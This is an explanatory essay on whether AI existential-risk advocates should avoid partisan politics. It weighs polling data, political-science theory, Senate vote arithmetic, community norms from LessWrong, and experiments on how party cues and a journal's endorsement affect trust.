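# Keeping AI existential risk out of partisan politics: the credibility argument and its costs

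## What partisan coding is, and the different ways of staying out of politics

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and advocates who work mainly on this risk and on less severe catastrophes. Many came to the subject through the rationalist movement, a loose network devoted to clear reasoning, or through effective altruism, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many in the community have argued for the abstention stance, which is to keep warnings about existential risk out of economic and party controversy so that both parties and scientists continue to take them seriously. Whether this is wise depends partly on what people are asked to abstain from, and "staying out of politics"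 can mean at least four different things.

### The communities and the parties

Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions, separates "safetyists", who do the research and publicly call for regulation, from effective altruists, who mostly fund the work. The guide lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind current AI, as a safetyist, and the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as effective altruist. The distinction is blurry in practice. The guide puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with the effective altruists, though he is a researcher and public advocate, not a funder.

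AI ethics is a different tradition of research and advocacy, concerned with harms that AI already does, such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and corporate power. Its best-known figure is probably Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science, and AI safety to mid-century control theory and, later, to the rationalists and effective altruists. According to the paper, the two sides mainly disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Safety people generally think that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics people think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The paper also calls the two-camp picture a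 caricature, since both sides worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and both believers and sceptics include people on the political left and right. Some safety advocates nonetheless keep some distance from AI ethics because they fear that association with it would give their own warning a left-wing label.

In 2020, similar shares of Republicans (48%) and Democrats (46%) told the Pew Research Center that they wanted more regulation of the big technology companies. By February 2024 the figures were 45% and 60%, as MediaPost reported in *Pew Finds Republicans And Democrats Agree On Something*. Republicans have their own complaint about the industry. In the same survey, most of them believed that the major companies lean towards liberals, according to Benton Institute's *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies* (2024).

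On AI the Republican side is split. Tech Brew (2025) described business-friendly Republicans as likelier than Democrats to oppose regulation, with a populist wing increasingly at odds with them, and 99 senators voted down a moratorium on state AI laws that summer. Republican voters mostly want rules. The gap between them and Democrats depends a good deal on the question:

| Poll, 2026 | Proposition | Democrats | Republicans |
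|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May | Protecting the public should come before innovation | 83% | 77% |
| Program for Public Consultation, July | Create a federal agency for AI | 85% | 79% |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October (Georgia only) | Government should do more, instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves | 82% | 61% |

Polling on international rules is less clear. Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found large majorities in both parties for a treaty regulating large-scale AI programs. Yet in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently, while six in ten Democrats preferred coordination. The wording probably explains much of this partisan gap, because Fox offered respondents a patriotic alternative. The wide gap in The Atlanta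 Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) may have a similar cause, since its question set government against companies.

### Coding, polarisation and salience

Partisan coding is the process by which the public and politicians come to treat a concern as belonging to one party or political camp. An issue is coded if you can guess a congressional candidate's party better than chance knowing only that the candidate cares a lot about the issue, and not which side they take. The more accurate your guesses, the stronger the coding.

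In *What Goes with Red and Blue?*, Goggin, Henderson and Theodoridis ran roughly this test. They showed American voters invented candidates, each with three randomly drawn issue priorities and some random biographical details, and asked which party each candidate belonged to. Because the candidates were invented, a guess counted as right if it matched the party predicted by other respondents' guesses. Voters with above-median political knowledge guessed right 68.1% of the time and the rest 60.2%, so even people who follow politics very little share most of these associations. The profiles listed priorities without positions, so raising a coded issue sends a partisan signal even when the tone is neutral.

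Pew Research Center's *Republican Party advantage on immigration narrows* (2026) provides a cruder measure, but one that covers AI directly. In July 2026, Pew asked adults which party they agreed with on twelve areas of policy. On AI, 23% chose the Republicans, 22% the Democrats and 51% neither. On the environment and climate the split was 30%, 44% and 24%, and "neither" did not exceed 33% in any area other than AI. Goggin and colleagues warn that partisans tend to name their own party whatever the issue, so an even total can conceal two opposed camps of similar size. That may well explain the result on the economy, 36% to 37%. It can't fully explain the result on AI, because half the public didn't pick a party. As of the summer of 2026, the general public had not coded AI policy as partisan, whatever politicians and activists were doing.

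Polarisation, by contrast, is a widening gap between the views that supporters of different parties hold on an issue. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026, and Boston 25 News reported the results in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. But only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI better, so opinion can differ by party well before people see the issue as belonging to either one.

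Partisan gaps can also depend on which party holds the presidency. In May 2024, under Joe Biden, 80% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats rated inflation a very big problem. By April 2026, under Donald Trump, 55% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did, according to *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026). These answers seem to reflect opinions of the president more than either party's ownership of inflation as an issue. The same may be true of confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports the change in that confidence.

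Salience is how much an issue matters to voters and politicians, whichever side they take. Money in politics is salient without being partisan. In Gracia and Shepard's survey, it topped a list of thirteen national problems, with 79% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans rating it a very big problem. Bike lanes seem to be the reverse, partisan but not salient. In *As the Midterms Approach, Voters Generally Affiliate Specific Issues With One Party* (2022), a survey by the progressive pollster Data for Progress, voters linked more bike lanes with the Democrats by 39% to 6%. The survey measured association, not importance, but bike lanes probably decide few congressional races.

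Climate change is a weaker example of this. It ranked last of ten issues in importance overall in a survey by Napolitan News Service (2026), but views differed sharply by party, with 63% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans calling it a very big problem.

AI is already a fairly salient issue. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, close to the 54% who were very concerned about the price of electricity.

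### Closed circles and open politics

An issue can also be thoroughly political without being partisan. Punctuated-equilibrium theory, the standard account of how issues rise and fall in American politics, helps to show why. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed it in the early 1990s, and Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) restate it in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. Governments, like people, have limited attention, so they usually leave most issues to small communities of specialists (officials, committees, interest groups) who work out of public view. This allows thousands of issues to be handled at once. Where one interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner and Jones call the arrangement a policy monopoly, and it depends on a widely accepted image of the issue. The monopoly over civilian nuclear power lasted as long as people associated the technology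 with economic progress and technical expertise.

Occasionally an issue moves into macropolitics, the theory's term for the arena of Congress, the president and the mass media, which can deal with only a few matters at a time. New participants get involved, usually wanting change, and policy can shift suddenly. This happened with crime in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

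Gun control fits the scheme, with a complication. In Good Authority's *Trump is at the NRA today* (2019), Matthew Lacombe drew on nearly eighty years of the National Rifle Association's magazine and found that the association had fought gun regulation since at least the 1930s but stayed nonpartisan until the 1970s. An alliance with one party would have invited the other to scrutinise the association's arrangement with the federal government, which paid it to run marksmanship programmes and let members of its clubs buy surplus military weapons cheaply. Gun law was mostly off the national agenda for some thirty years.

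President Kennedy's assassination in 1963 put gun control back on the political agenda. Congress then cut its support for the NRA, and a rising conservative movement, the New Right, began to court the association's members. The NRA's senior officials were reluctant to align with a party, but hardline members took the leadership from them at the 1977 annual meeting in Cincinnati. In 1980 the NRA endorsed Ronald Reagan, which The Nation's *How the NRA Became an Organization for Aspiring Vigilantes (Part 2)* describes as its first presidential endorsement in 109 years. In *How Long Has the NRA Been Fighting Gun Control?*, the historian Patrick Charles accepts 1977 as a turning point but objects to treating it as the birth of the gun rights movement. By 2019, Lacombe judged serious gun legislation nearly impossible whenever Republicans held either chamber of Congress or the White House.

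Gun policy left the closed circle of specialists in 1963 but became firmly partisan only in the later 1970s, so for more than a decade it was openly debated without belonging to either party. Publicity and partisanship are separate steps, so an advocate who fears partisanship need not avoid publicity, and may not be able to. In the theory, specialist circles produce small adjustments, while large policy changes almost always require a period of wide public attention. An advocate can work quietly for years on better testing standards, but probably can't secure an international treaty to halt development that way.

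### Four policies that share a name

Imagine an advocate who runs a small group in Washington that warns about loss of control over AI. A reporter asks whether she supports a tax on companies that replace workers with AI systems.

If her policy is not to discuss politics at all, she declines to answer. She would also have to decline a question about a bill to license the most powerful models, which leaves her little to discuss except technical findings. This policy is hard to keep up when she is warning about something that governments would have to act on.

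Having no party ties is a much looser standard. She endorses no candidates and takes no party money, but she is free to praise or condemn the tax, provided she would say the same whichever party had proposed it. The National Rifle Association used to work this way, and its magazine took outspoken positions on foreign policy and criminal justice as well as guns.

Suppose instead that she seeks support from both parties. Before she weighs the merits of the tax, she looks at who else supports it. She can back it if it has both a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. If only Democrats sponsor it, she waits or proposes a version that some Republican could sign. She can still take strong positions under this policy. Texas Public Radio describes the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders appearing at the same Washington conference in September 2026 to demand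 heavy restrictions on AI. In elections, this policy becomes the transpartisan strategy, which means backing candidates and sponsors from both parties. Donating to one Democrat and one Republican fits that strategy but breaks a rule against party ties.

A policy of taking no position on unrelated causes doesn't help her until she decides whether the tax is unrelated. If she sees it as a quarrel over who gets the money, she can say that her group works on other things. But she may worry about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the human participation they depended on. A tax that slows the replacement of workers is then arguably part of her subject. A political position is load-bearing if the safety goal cannot be reached without it. Under the policy, she speaks on load-bearing positions and stays quiet on the rest,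 so the difficulty lies in deciding which positions are load-bearing.

Organizations combine these policies in different ways. Pew calls itself nonpartisan and says it takes no policy positions, but it publishes on politics constantly. People who take the abstention stance usually avoid both party ties and unrelated causes, and they classify economic questions such as the automation tax as unrelated. That classification is much easier to dispute than the two rules themselves.

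### Believed as a scientist, trusted as a political actor

The stance is meant to protect two kinds of credibility. An advocate has scientific credibility when people believe what she tells them about how AI systems behave and how likely they are to fail. She has political credibility when people expect her to be honest with them, which means that her bill does what she says it does, that it doesn't hide some other agenda, and that she won't use the issue against them at the next election.

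Critics attack the scientific claims about AI risk separately from the people who make them. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* lists several complaints from the ethics side. One is that safety researchers fail to explain how AI would cause extinction and rely on faulty analogies with nuclear weapons. Another concerns conflicts of interest, including among political advisers, and would stand even if every forecast were sound. Texas Public Radio quotes a slogan that the US Defense Department posted in September 2026, "Americanism, not effective altruism". The slogan places the people who estimate the risk in a hostile camp without disputing their estimates.

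A Republican senator might find the advocate's account of the danger convincing and still refuse to work with her once she has endorsed the automation tax, because he now expects her group to help his opponent. The engineers who read her technical reports may not care about the tax. But if one of her predictions fails badly, they will be the first to stop trusting her, and even a perfect record of party neutrality won't restore their trust.

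## The argument for abstention, premise by premise

The AI safety community's political habits owe a lot to *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, a short 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky about choosing examples when teaching clear reasoning. It became a standard text on LessWrong, the rationalists' main online forum. Yudkowsky argues that humans evolved in conditions where ending up on the wrong side of a political dispute could get you killed, so a modern argument about the minimum wage sets off reactions suited to a fight. People back every argument on their own side, including the bad ones, because criticising one feels like treachery.

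Yudkowsky illustrates this with a textbook problem from AI. All Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so is he a pacifist? The problem concerns nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, and any two conflicting generalisations would have worked as well. Choosing Republicans distracts readers from the logic and may make Republican students feel unwelcome in the field. Yudkowsky advises writers to take their examples from outside current politics, though they can use a historical figure such as Louis XVI if the point is inherently political.

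Yudkowsky calls politics an important domain for individuals to reason about, and says in the essay that he isn't asking readers to be apolitical. He thinks someone whose topic is actually a ban on teaching evolution should discuss it, but without blaming the whole Republican Party. A reader could follow all of this advice and still campaign for an AI treaty or a tax on automation.

### From a rule about examples to a rule about reputation

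LessWrong's moderators broadened the advice when the site relaunched in 2017. *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines* asked members to keep "hot-button political issues" to a minimum on the front page, and quoted Yudkowsky in support. The reasons given were mostly practical. Such issues spread quickly and crowd out other topics, plenty of people already discuss them elsewhere, and the discussion usually depends on passing news. Members could still write what they liked on their personal blogs within the site.

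In January 2020, before the presidential election, LessWrong's moderators said they might hide election posts from the home page and the list of recent discussions. In *Mod Notice about Election Discussion*, they conceded that Yudkowsky's essay had turned into "a norm a bit more expansive than the original post suggests". Raemon (2021), in *LessWrong Political Prerequisites*, asked members to read a set of posts before discussing politics on the site. The Effective Altruism Forum adopted a similar policy. *Politics on the EA Forum* did not ban posts for being political, but during a presidential campaign it kept some kinds, including advocacy for candidates, off the homepage. LessWrong's administrators have since stopped discouraging discussion of American politics in general, though they still want front-page posts to be timeless and nonpartisan.

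Most of these reasons concern the quality of discussion, but the moderators' 2020 notice also lists "reputation harms" among the reasons good contributors might leave a forum that became political. A member replying to the notice asked how the site could avoid a reputation for politically incorrect ideas when its members had only argued about them in good faith.

The connection with existential risk was explicit by 2019, when one LessWrong member proposed relaxing the norm. Another objected that he wanted a place to discuss AI safety and existential risk without outsiders linking him to political views, which he thought they would do whether or not he held them. He did not object to political discussion itself and suggested having it in person. The first member replied that existential risk is inherently political, and that a growing movement would eventually run into other people's politics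 and do badly if its members had avoided learning how politics works.

This objection is about what outsiders will think, and it needs different evidence from Yudkowsky's claim about how people reason. Even if he is right that politics makes people argue badly, that wouldn't show that silence about taxes makes a senator more willing to listen to a warning about AI.

### The four premises

Written out, the argument for the abstention stance has four premises:

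1. Adequate AI policy needs support that survives a change of party.
2. If people associate the warning with one political camp, the other camp discounts it.
3. Advocates can prevent that association by how they behave.
4. The topics they give up cost them little.

Together, these four premises imply that advocates should keep the warning out of economic and party controversy, and the argument needs all four. If one party could pass adequate rules and keep them in force, advocates should join whichever party was friendlier. If association with one camp did no harm, the Washington advocate from the previous section could endorse the automation tax without hurting her standing with her Republican senator. If opponents were going to attach a party label to the issue whatever she did, staying silent about the tax would gain her nothing. And if the tax mattered a great deal to whether humans keep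 control of their future, she might be right to support it even if she lost the senator.

Each premise can also be partly true, so it helps to set the argument out as a comparison. Let *p* be the amount by which abstention lowers the probability that the warning acquires a party label, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of staying quiet. Abstention is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*

Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to think *L* is large, premise 3 is a reason to think *p* is large, and premise 4 is a reason to think *C* is small. Suppose, for illustration, that abstention would cut the chance of a party label from 60% to 50%. Then *p* is 0.1, and the loss from a label has to be more than ten times the loss from silence for abstention to be worthwhile. So you can believe that partisanship would be terrible and still reject abstention, if you think the label depends mostly on what other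 people do.

The size of *L* also depends on which policies you think are necessary. A party that opposes regulation in general may still accept particular rules. For instance, many Republicans support keeping guns from people under domestic-violence restraining orders. So an advocate who thinks incident reporting and some testing would be enough has less to lose from partisanship than one who thinks survival requires a worldwide limit on AI development.

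### Does AI policy need both parties?

The midterm elections of November 2026 make it possible to test premise 1 with actual numbers. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, while Donald Trump remains president until January 2029. Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026) put the new Senate majority at 51–49 or better. BolNews' *Democrats win control of US Senate, flipping chamber from GOP* (2026) counted 52 Democratic seats, with the races in Minnesota, Michigan, Maine and Alaska still undecided. Taking 52 as the base, this is how many Republican senators the Democrats would need if they all voted together:

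| Route | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Budget reconciliation (taxes and spending only) | 51 | 0 |
| Ordinary bill | 60 | 8 |
| Overriding a presidential veto | 67 | 15 |
| Approving a treaty | 67 | 15 |

Ordinary bills need 60 votes in the Senate because a minority of senators can filibuster, or prolong debate to prevent a vote. Even if Democrats had won all four undecided races, they would have been at least four votes short. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes.

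The veto matters here because the Trump administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates, as National Law Review (2026) notes. The article predicts that AI bills will need bipartisan support or will have to be attached to legislation that Congress must pass, such as the annual defence bill. It rates measures that both parties already support, such as children's online safety and export controls on chips, as the most likely to pass.

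A president can act without Congress by issuing an executive order, but a successor can revoke it just as easily. Joe Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

One party can still do a fair amount alone. A House or Senate majority controls hearings and subpoenas, and National Law Review expects Democrats to use them on AI safety incidents from early 2027. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five leading developers to notify Congress within two days of discovering a safety or misalignment incident. Democrats can also block federal legislation that would override state AI laws, which leaves California, New York and other states free to set rules that companies have to follow in practice. An advocate who mainly wants incident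 reporting in California, for example, may not need any Republican votes. Premise 1 is therefore strong for federal statutes and treaties but fairly weak for oversight and state law.

One objection is that much of the most important American legislation of recent decades passed with only one party's votes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which expanded health insurance, and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidised clean energy, passed without a Republican vote, and the 2017 tax cuts passed without a Democratic one. Some of these laws have lasted, too. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but their attempt to repeal parts of the Affordable Care Act failed in the Senate by one vote. On this view, advocates who wait for both parties may miss the brief periods when one party could act.

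Part of the reply is how those laws passed. Democrats had 60 senators when the Senate approved the Affordable Care Act, and neither party has had that many since early 2010. The 2017 and 2022 laws went through budget reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster but excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A licensing system for powerful AI models would probably fail that test. Legislators can stretch the rule, and Republicans tried to in 2025 by tying their moratorium on state AI laws to broadband funding, but reconciliation is poorly suited to writing safety rules.

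A tax on automation or data centres would fit much better. This is awkward for the abstention stance, because the policies one party can most easily pass alone are mostly economic ones, which advocates who abstain would stay out of. National Law Review reports that Democratic leaders on the tax-writing committees already list AI and data centre taxation among their priorities. Trump could veto such a tax, but a Democratic president could sign one passed by bare Democratic majorities in both chambers.

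The reply also depends on why laws survive. By 2017 millions of people had insurance through the Affordable Care Act and would have noticed losing it. An AI safety rule works by preventing accidents, so the people who notice it are mostly the companies that pay to comply. Even visible benefits may not protect a law. The Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy credits supported factories in many Republican districts, but Republicans cut back a large part of them in 2025. A safety law that only Democrats had backed would probably be easier to repeal than the Affordable Care Act or the credits. The polls in the previous section weaken this argument somewhat, since most Republican voters want AI rules and might object to losing them.

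Timing affects premise 1. If the most dangerous systems arrive before 2029, a law could help without outlasting the current administration, but any federal law would have to get past the current president. Republican cooperation would therefore be more urgent, and durability less important, than if advocates had twenty years.

Broad support can also fade without an issue becoming partisan. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Jess Whittlestone compares the British government's "AI Safety Summit" of November 2023 with the Paris "AI Action Summit" of early 2025. The two were nominally part of the same series, but in Paris Vice President JD Vance announced that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone lists changes of government as one possible cause of the shift, along with competing priorities and a stronger sense of rivalry over AI. Staying out of party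 politics would do little about the last two.

Even if advocates need Republican votes, neutrality may not win them. National Law Review suggests that a poor election result could lead the administration and congressional Republicans to reconsider their resistance to regulation, given how many voters want it. Politicians who change position because they lost seats are responding to voters, and they may not care whether AI researchers avoided taking sides. Premise 1 gives advocates a good reason to want support from both parties, but abstention is only one way to seek it.

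### Advice for experts and organisations

The most practical version of the stance is advice to individual experts who warn about the risk in public. It comes from Max Winga, a former physicist who works on messaging at ControlAI, a group campaigning for an international ban on superintelligent AI. He distinguishes influencers, whose audiences follow them for their personalities and opinions, from professionals, whose audiences want to hear what they know about one subject. He counts experts who warn about AI as professionals and thinks they should behave accordingly.

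Suppose a computer scientist who often discusses AI on television posts an angry comment about an immigration scandal. Part of her audience now sees her as an opponent. When she next meets politicians from that side, industry lobbyists can show them her post instead of answering her arguments about AI. They can also use it against her colleagues. She has probably changed nobody's mind about immigration, because nobody followed her for her views on it. If a reporter asks about the scandal, she can say that it is outside her expertise, and most people will respect the answer. If a political dispute involves AI, she can set out the main positions fairly and explain where AI risk bears on them.

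Some readers doubted that this advice works. People are good at guessing an expert's politics from hints and omissions, and once they have guessed, a show of neutrality can make them more suspicious. The doubters had in mind doctors who supported large protests in 2020 while defending restrictions on other gatherings. One reader thought that such a doctor should state the medical risk and say openly that her support for the protest was a moral judgement. Under Winga's advice, she would leave out the moral judgement. Which approach preserves more trust is an empirical question, and an audience that already suspects her may well prefer that she be open.

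Another reader argued that the advice was out of date, since the head of the US Defense Department had already publicly attacked effective altruism during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Winga replied that officials treated Anthropic as "woke" because experts had strayed into partisan politics. That may be partly true, but if every attack is taken as evidence that somebody had been partisan, no attack could ever count against premise 3. Testing the premise would require a case in which advocates stayed out of partisan politics and opponents attached a party label to them anyway.

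Effective altruists who want to prevent politicisation have suggested that advocates across the movement use plain language about shared values and, where they can, present the risk as a technical problem, as campaigners did with the ozone layer. They also suggest giving journalists of different political leanings early access to findings. Another suggestion is that AI companies could report accidents to a confidential database, like the one airlines and pilots use, so that disputes start from agreed facts.

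These effective altruists share the worry that association with AI ethics could give safety groups a left-wing label, so they advise those groups not to merge with the ethics movement. But they also advise them not to appear to oppose it or compete with it for attention. They have good reason for the second recommendation, since Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) observe that the perceived conflict between the two fields already affects how much people working on AI development and governance trust each other and collaborate.

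This kind of neutrality is hard to maintain. If an ethics group asks a safety group to co-sign a letter supporting independent audits of AI systems, signing would associate the two groups, and refusing would look like opposition. The safety group could ask a conservative organisation to sign too, which would help it look less partisan, but it would then be building a coalition rather than abstaining.

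### The asteroid and the second cause

The 2026 essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues for restraint with an analogy. An astronomer finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress, founds an institute to deflect the asteroid and starts raising money. She also posts constantly about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will wonder how real the asteroid threat is if she has attention to spare for other issues, and they will begin to treat it as one more political cause.

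In this story, the campaigner's position on zoning hurts the asteroid campaign in two ways. First, people doubt her sincerity because they expect someone who believes in a catastrophe to concentrate on it. They would doubt it even if both parties agreed with her about zoning. Second, people who dislike her view on zoning start to dislike the asteroid campaign. Only the second effect has much to do with partisanship. Zoning reform has supporters and opponents in both parties, so the example is a better argument for sticking to one subject than for avoiding party politics.

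A commenter on the essay offered Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, as a counterexample to the sincerity effect. Stallman posts about many subjects, but the commenter had no doubt that he regards climate change as an existential threat. The author replied that every unrelated opinion pushes some people away without helping the main cause. In doing so, the author conceded part of the sincerity argument and relied on association instead.

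A larger weakness of the analogy is that nobody builds asteroids, and changing zoning laws doesn't alter their paths. A closer comparison might be an asteroid that several companies are towing towards Earth for its minerals. The astronomer would then have good reason to discuss who owns the mining rights and who profits from moving faster, as part of the same cause. Critics of abstention think economic and corporate questions about AI are like the mining rights, while defenders tend to treat them as a separate issue, like zoning.

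Someone could accept all of the essay's reasoning and still campaign for an automation tax. The essay rejects staying out of politics altogether and objects only to "hobby politics", meaning positions that the safety goal doesn't require, such as opinions on feminism or the Middle East. Treaties, licensing and regulation of the computing power used for AI are acceptable subjects. The essay doesn't discuss automation taxes, but its central aims include preventing humanity's full disempowerment as well as its extinction.

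It ends with three rules:

- Safety organisations should be formally nonpartisan, with no institutional opinions on other subjects and no endorsements, except perhaps ones related to AI safety.
- The more public a person's role in AI safety, the more they should keep their other causes to themselves.
- The movement should actively cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

The exception in the rule on endorsements could leave the rule with little effect. An organisation that endorses candidates for their records on AI may find in some years that nearly all of them belong to one party. It would then have to leave out some deserving candidates, endorse weaker ones from the other party, or accept that it looks partisan. The rule about public roles is less strict for a junior researcher than for the head of an institute. This makes sense, though journalists can quickly bring a junior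 researcher's posts to wide attention.

The rule about champions requires courting politicians in both parties, which isn't abstention. The essay includes it because climate campaigners appealed to universal values and the issue became partisan anyway, partly because hostile industries worked to make it so. The essay concludes that bipartisan support is unstable and needs constant effort to maintain. This version of premise 3 is weaker and more believable than the claim that discipline alone keeps an issue neutral. It also makes the stance more demanding, since courting politicians takes money, staff and concessions.

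Restraint is also hard to enforce. The essay describes credibility as something everyone in the movement shares, so one prominent person can lose what hundreds of others have built up. A researcher who stays silent gives up something she cares about but barely changes how the public sees AI safety. If many people decide to speak out for this reason, the norm collapses. The *p* defined earlier might therefore be substantial for the movement acting together but close to zero for any one member.

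### The price of silence

Advocates of abstention spend the least time on premise 4. They usually illustrate it with subjects unrelated to AI, where it is easy to accept. An AI expert who says nothing about housing, for example, probably gives up very little influence over housing policy.

Silence does more harm when it covers politics that affects AI. *Politics is an EA blindspot* (2025) argues that nonpartisan norms in effective altruism, which it says extend to funding decisions and influential members' public statements, may do more harm than people realise. If nobody discusses political developments openly, members take them less seriously and nobody does the research that depends on understanding them. The community then has a poor model of the US government, which is probably the most important actor for AI policy.

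During the 2019 dispute on LessWrong, members argued about this kind of drawback using the example of a calculator that must never show the number 13. One thought the restriction was harmless if the calculator worked normally and only refused to display that answer. A critic replied that people use results as steps in longer calculations. If 6 + 7 is forbidden, you can't work out (6 + 7) + 1 either, although nobody objects to 14. Similarly, an AI researcher who avoids the subject of corporate lobbying may misjudge whether companies will follow voluntary safety commitments.

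Private discussion partly solves this problem, as the member who wanted to keep politics offline suggested. A safety group can study lobbying internally and publish only its conclusions about safety commitments. But outsiders can't check the unpublished reasoning, and people who don't live near the community's main centres, such as the San Francisco Bay Area, miss most of the conversation. Private discussion also doesn't help an advocate change public policy on a subject she avoids in public. She can think carefully about the automation tax in private, but if it turns out to matter for safety, she will eventually have to support it publicly.

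## Does association with one party make people discount a warning?

The second premise of the argument for abstention is that when people associate a warning with one political camp, the other camp discounts it. A Republican who associates warnings about AI with Democrats might stop believing that AI is dangerous, still believe it but lose trust in the people who warn about it, or stop reading what they publish. Researchers have measured these reactions separately, and they don't always occur together.

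### What a party label does to an argument

A party cue is information about where a party or its leaders stand that people use to form their own opinions. Few voters have time to study a bill on AI licensing, so following politicians they usually agree with is often a sensible shortcut. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* describes several studies of party cues. In one, Hill and Huber (2019) told people how each party had voted on a bill in Congress, and people moved towards the position of their own party's politicians.

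A party label can also change what people think a policy contains. *What's in a Cue* reports this effect, based on six experiments in the United States and Denmark. If only Democrats sponsor an automation tax, a Republican may assume that the money will go to programmes he dislikes, whatever the bill says. An advocate can correct that mistake by explaining the bill, but she will find it much harder to overcome plain dislike of the sponsors.

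Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, found no evidence for many political scientists' suspicion that party loyalty stops people from taking in arguments at all. Two of them describe the experiment in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*. They asked more than 5,000 Donald Trump and Joe Biden voters about five of 24 policy issues each. Before answering, a respondent saw their leader's position, a short argument against that position, both, or neither. The leader's position moved opinion, often by more than the argument did. But the argument moved people about as much when they knew their leader disagreed with it as when they didn't. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the results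 and found that they held up.

Take a hypothetical case in which a good argument for AI licensing raises Republican support by 4 points and Trump's opposition lowers it by 6. Republicans who encounter both end up 2 points less supportive. The argument still has its full effect, because without it they would be 6 points less supportive. On this evidence, a hostile party leader is a serious obstacle for AI advocates but doesn't make their arguments useless.

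The experiment differs from the advocate's situation in two ways. The respondents learned that their own leader disagreed with an argument, whereas she worries that Republicans will see her as belonging to the other side. The experiment also presented the argument to every respondent, but elsewhere people can avoid a source they distrust, so they may never hear her argument.

### Endorsements, posts and policy advice

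The clearest evidence of this kind of avoidance comes from a study of the journal *Nature*, which endorsed Biden for president in 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 American adults the following summer. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and half read about the journal's new visual design. Later in the survey, they could choose where to read about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Of the Trump supporters who read about the design, 37% asked for articles from *Nature*. Reading about the endorsement instead lowered that share by 14 percentage points, at a time when the Delta variant was spreading and people had good reason to want the information.

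The endorsement also greatly reduced Trump supporters' stated trust in *Nature*. Their belief that it gives well-informed advice dropped by 0.85 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread), and their belief that it is unbiased dropped by 0.63. Biden supporters rated the journal 0.11 standard deviations better informed, but Zhang detected no increase in how impartial they thought it was. Readers of the design story already differed by party in how well informed they thought *Nature* was, and the endorsement made that gap about three and a half times as wide. It had no detectable effect on readers' opinions of the two candidates. *Nature*'s editors replied that they would nevertheless keep endorsing candidates when the occasion demanded it.

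Trump supporters also lost some trust in American scientists generally, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. This matters for AI safety because it supports the claim that when one advocate loses credibility, others do too, although Zhang cautions that the effect may not extend much beyond famous journals. A Nobel laureate who endorses a candidate probably does more damage to her colleagues' credibility than a junior researcher would.

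The fall in trust was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who felt sure that *Nature* had made one. An organisation with a reputation for neutrality therefore has the most to lose from its first partisan act. The case for restraint weakens once people consider the organisation partisan, because it then has less to lose.

The survey also showed everyone a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. The group that knew about the endorsement accepted the statement and the underlying science about as readily as the other group. Trump supporters in that group trusted *Nature* less, but they were not measurably less likely to accept what it said about climate change. That is mildly encouraging, but most people had settled views on climate change by 2021, and views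 on AI are probably easier to shift.

Zhang measured reactions only once, immediately after people read about the endorsement, so we don't know how long the distrust lasted. Most Americans presumably never heard about the editorial. The result shows how an endorsement can affect people who notice it, which makes it a reasonable guide for an advocate whose opponents will publicize any endorsement.

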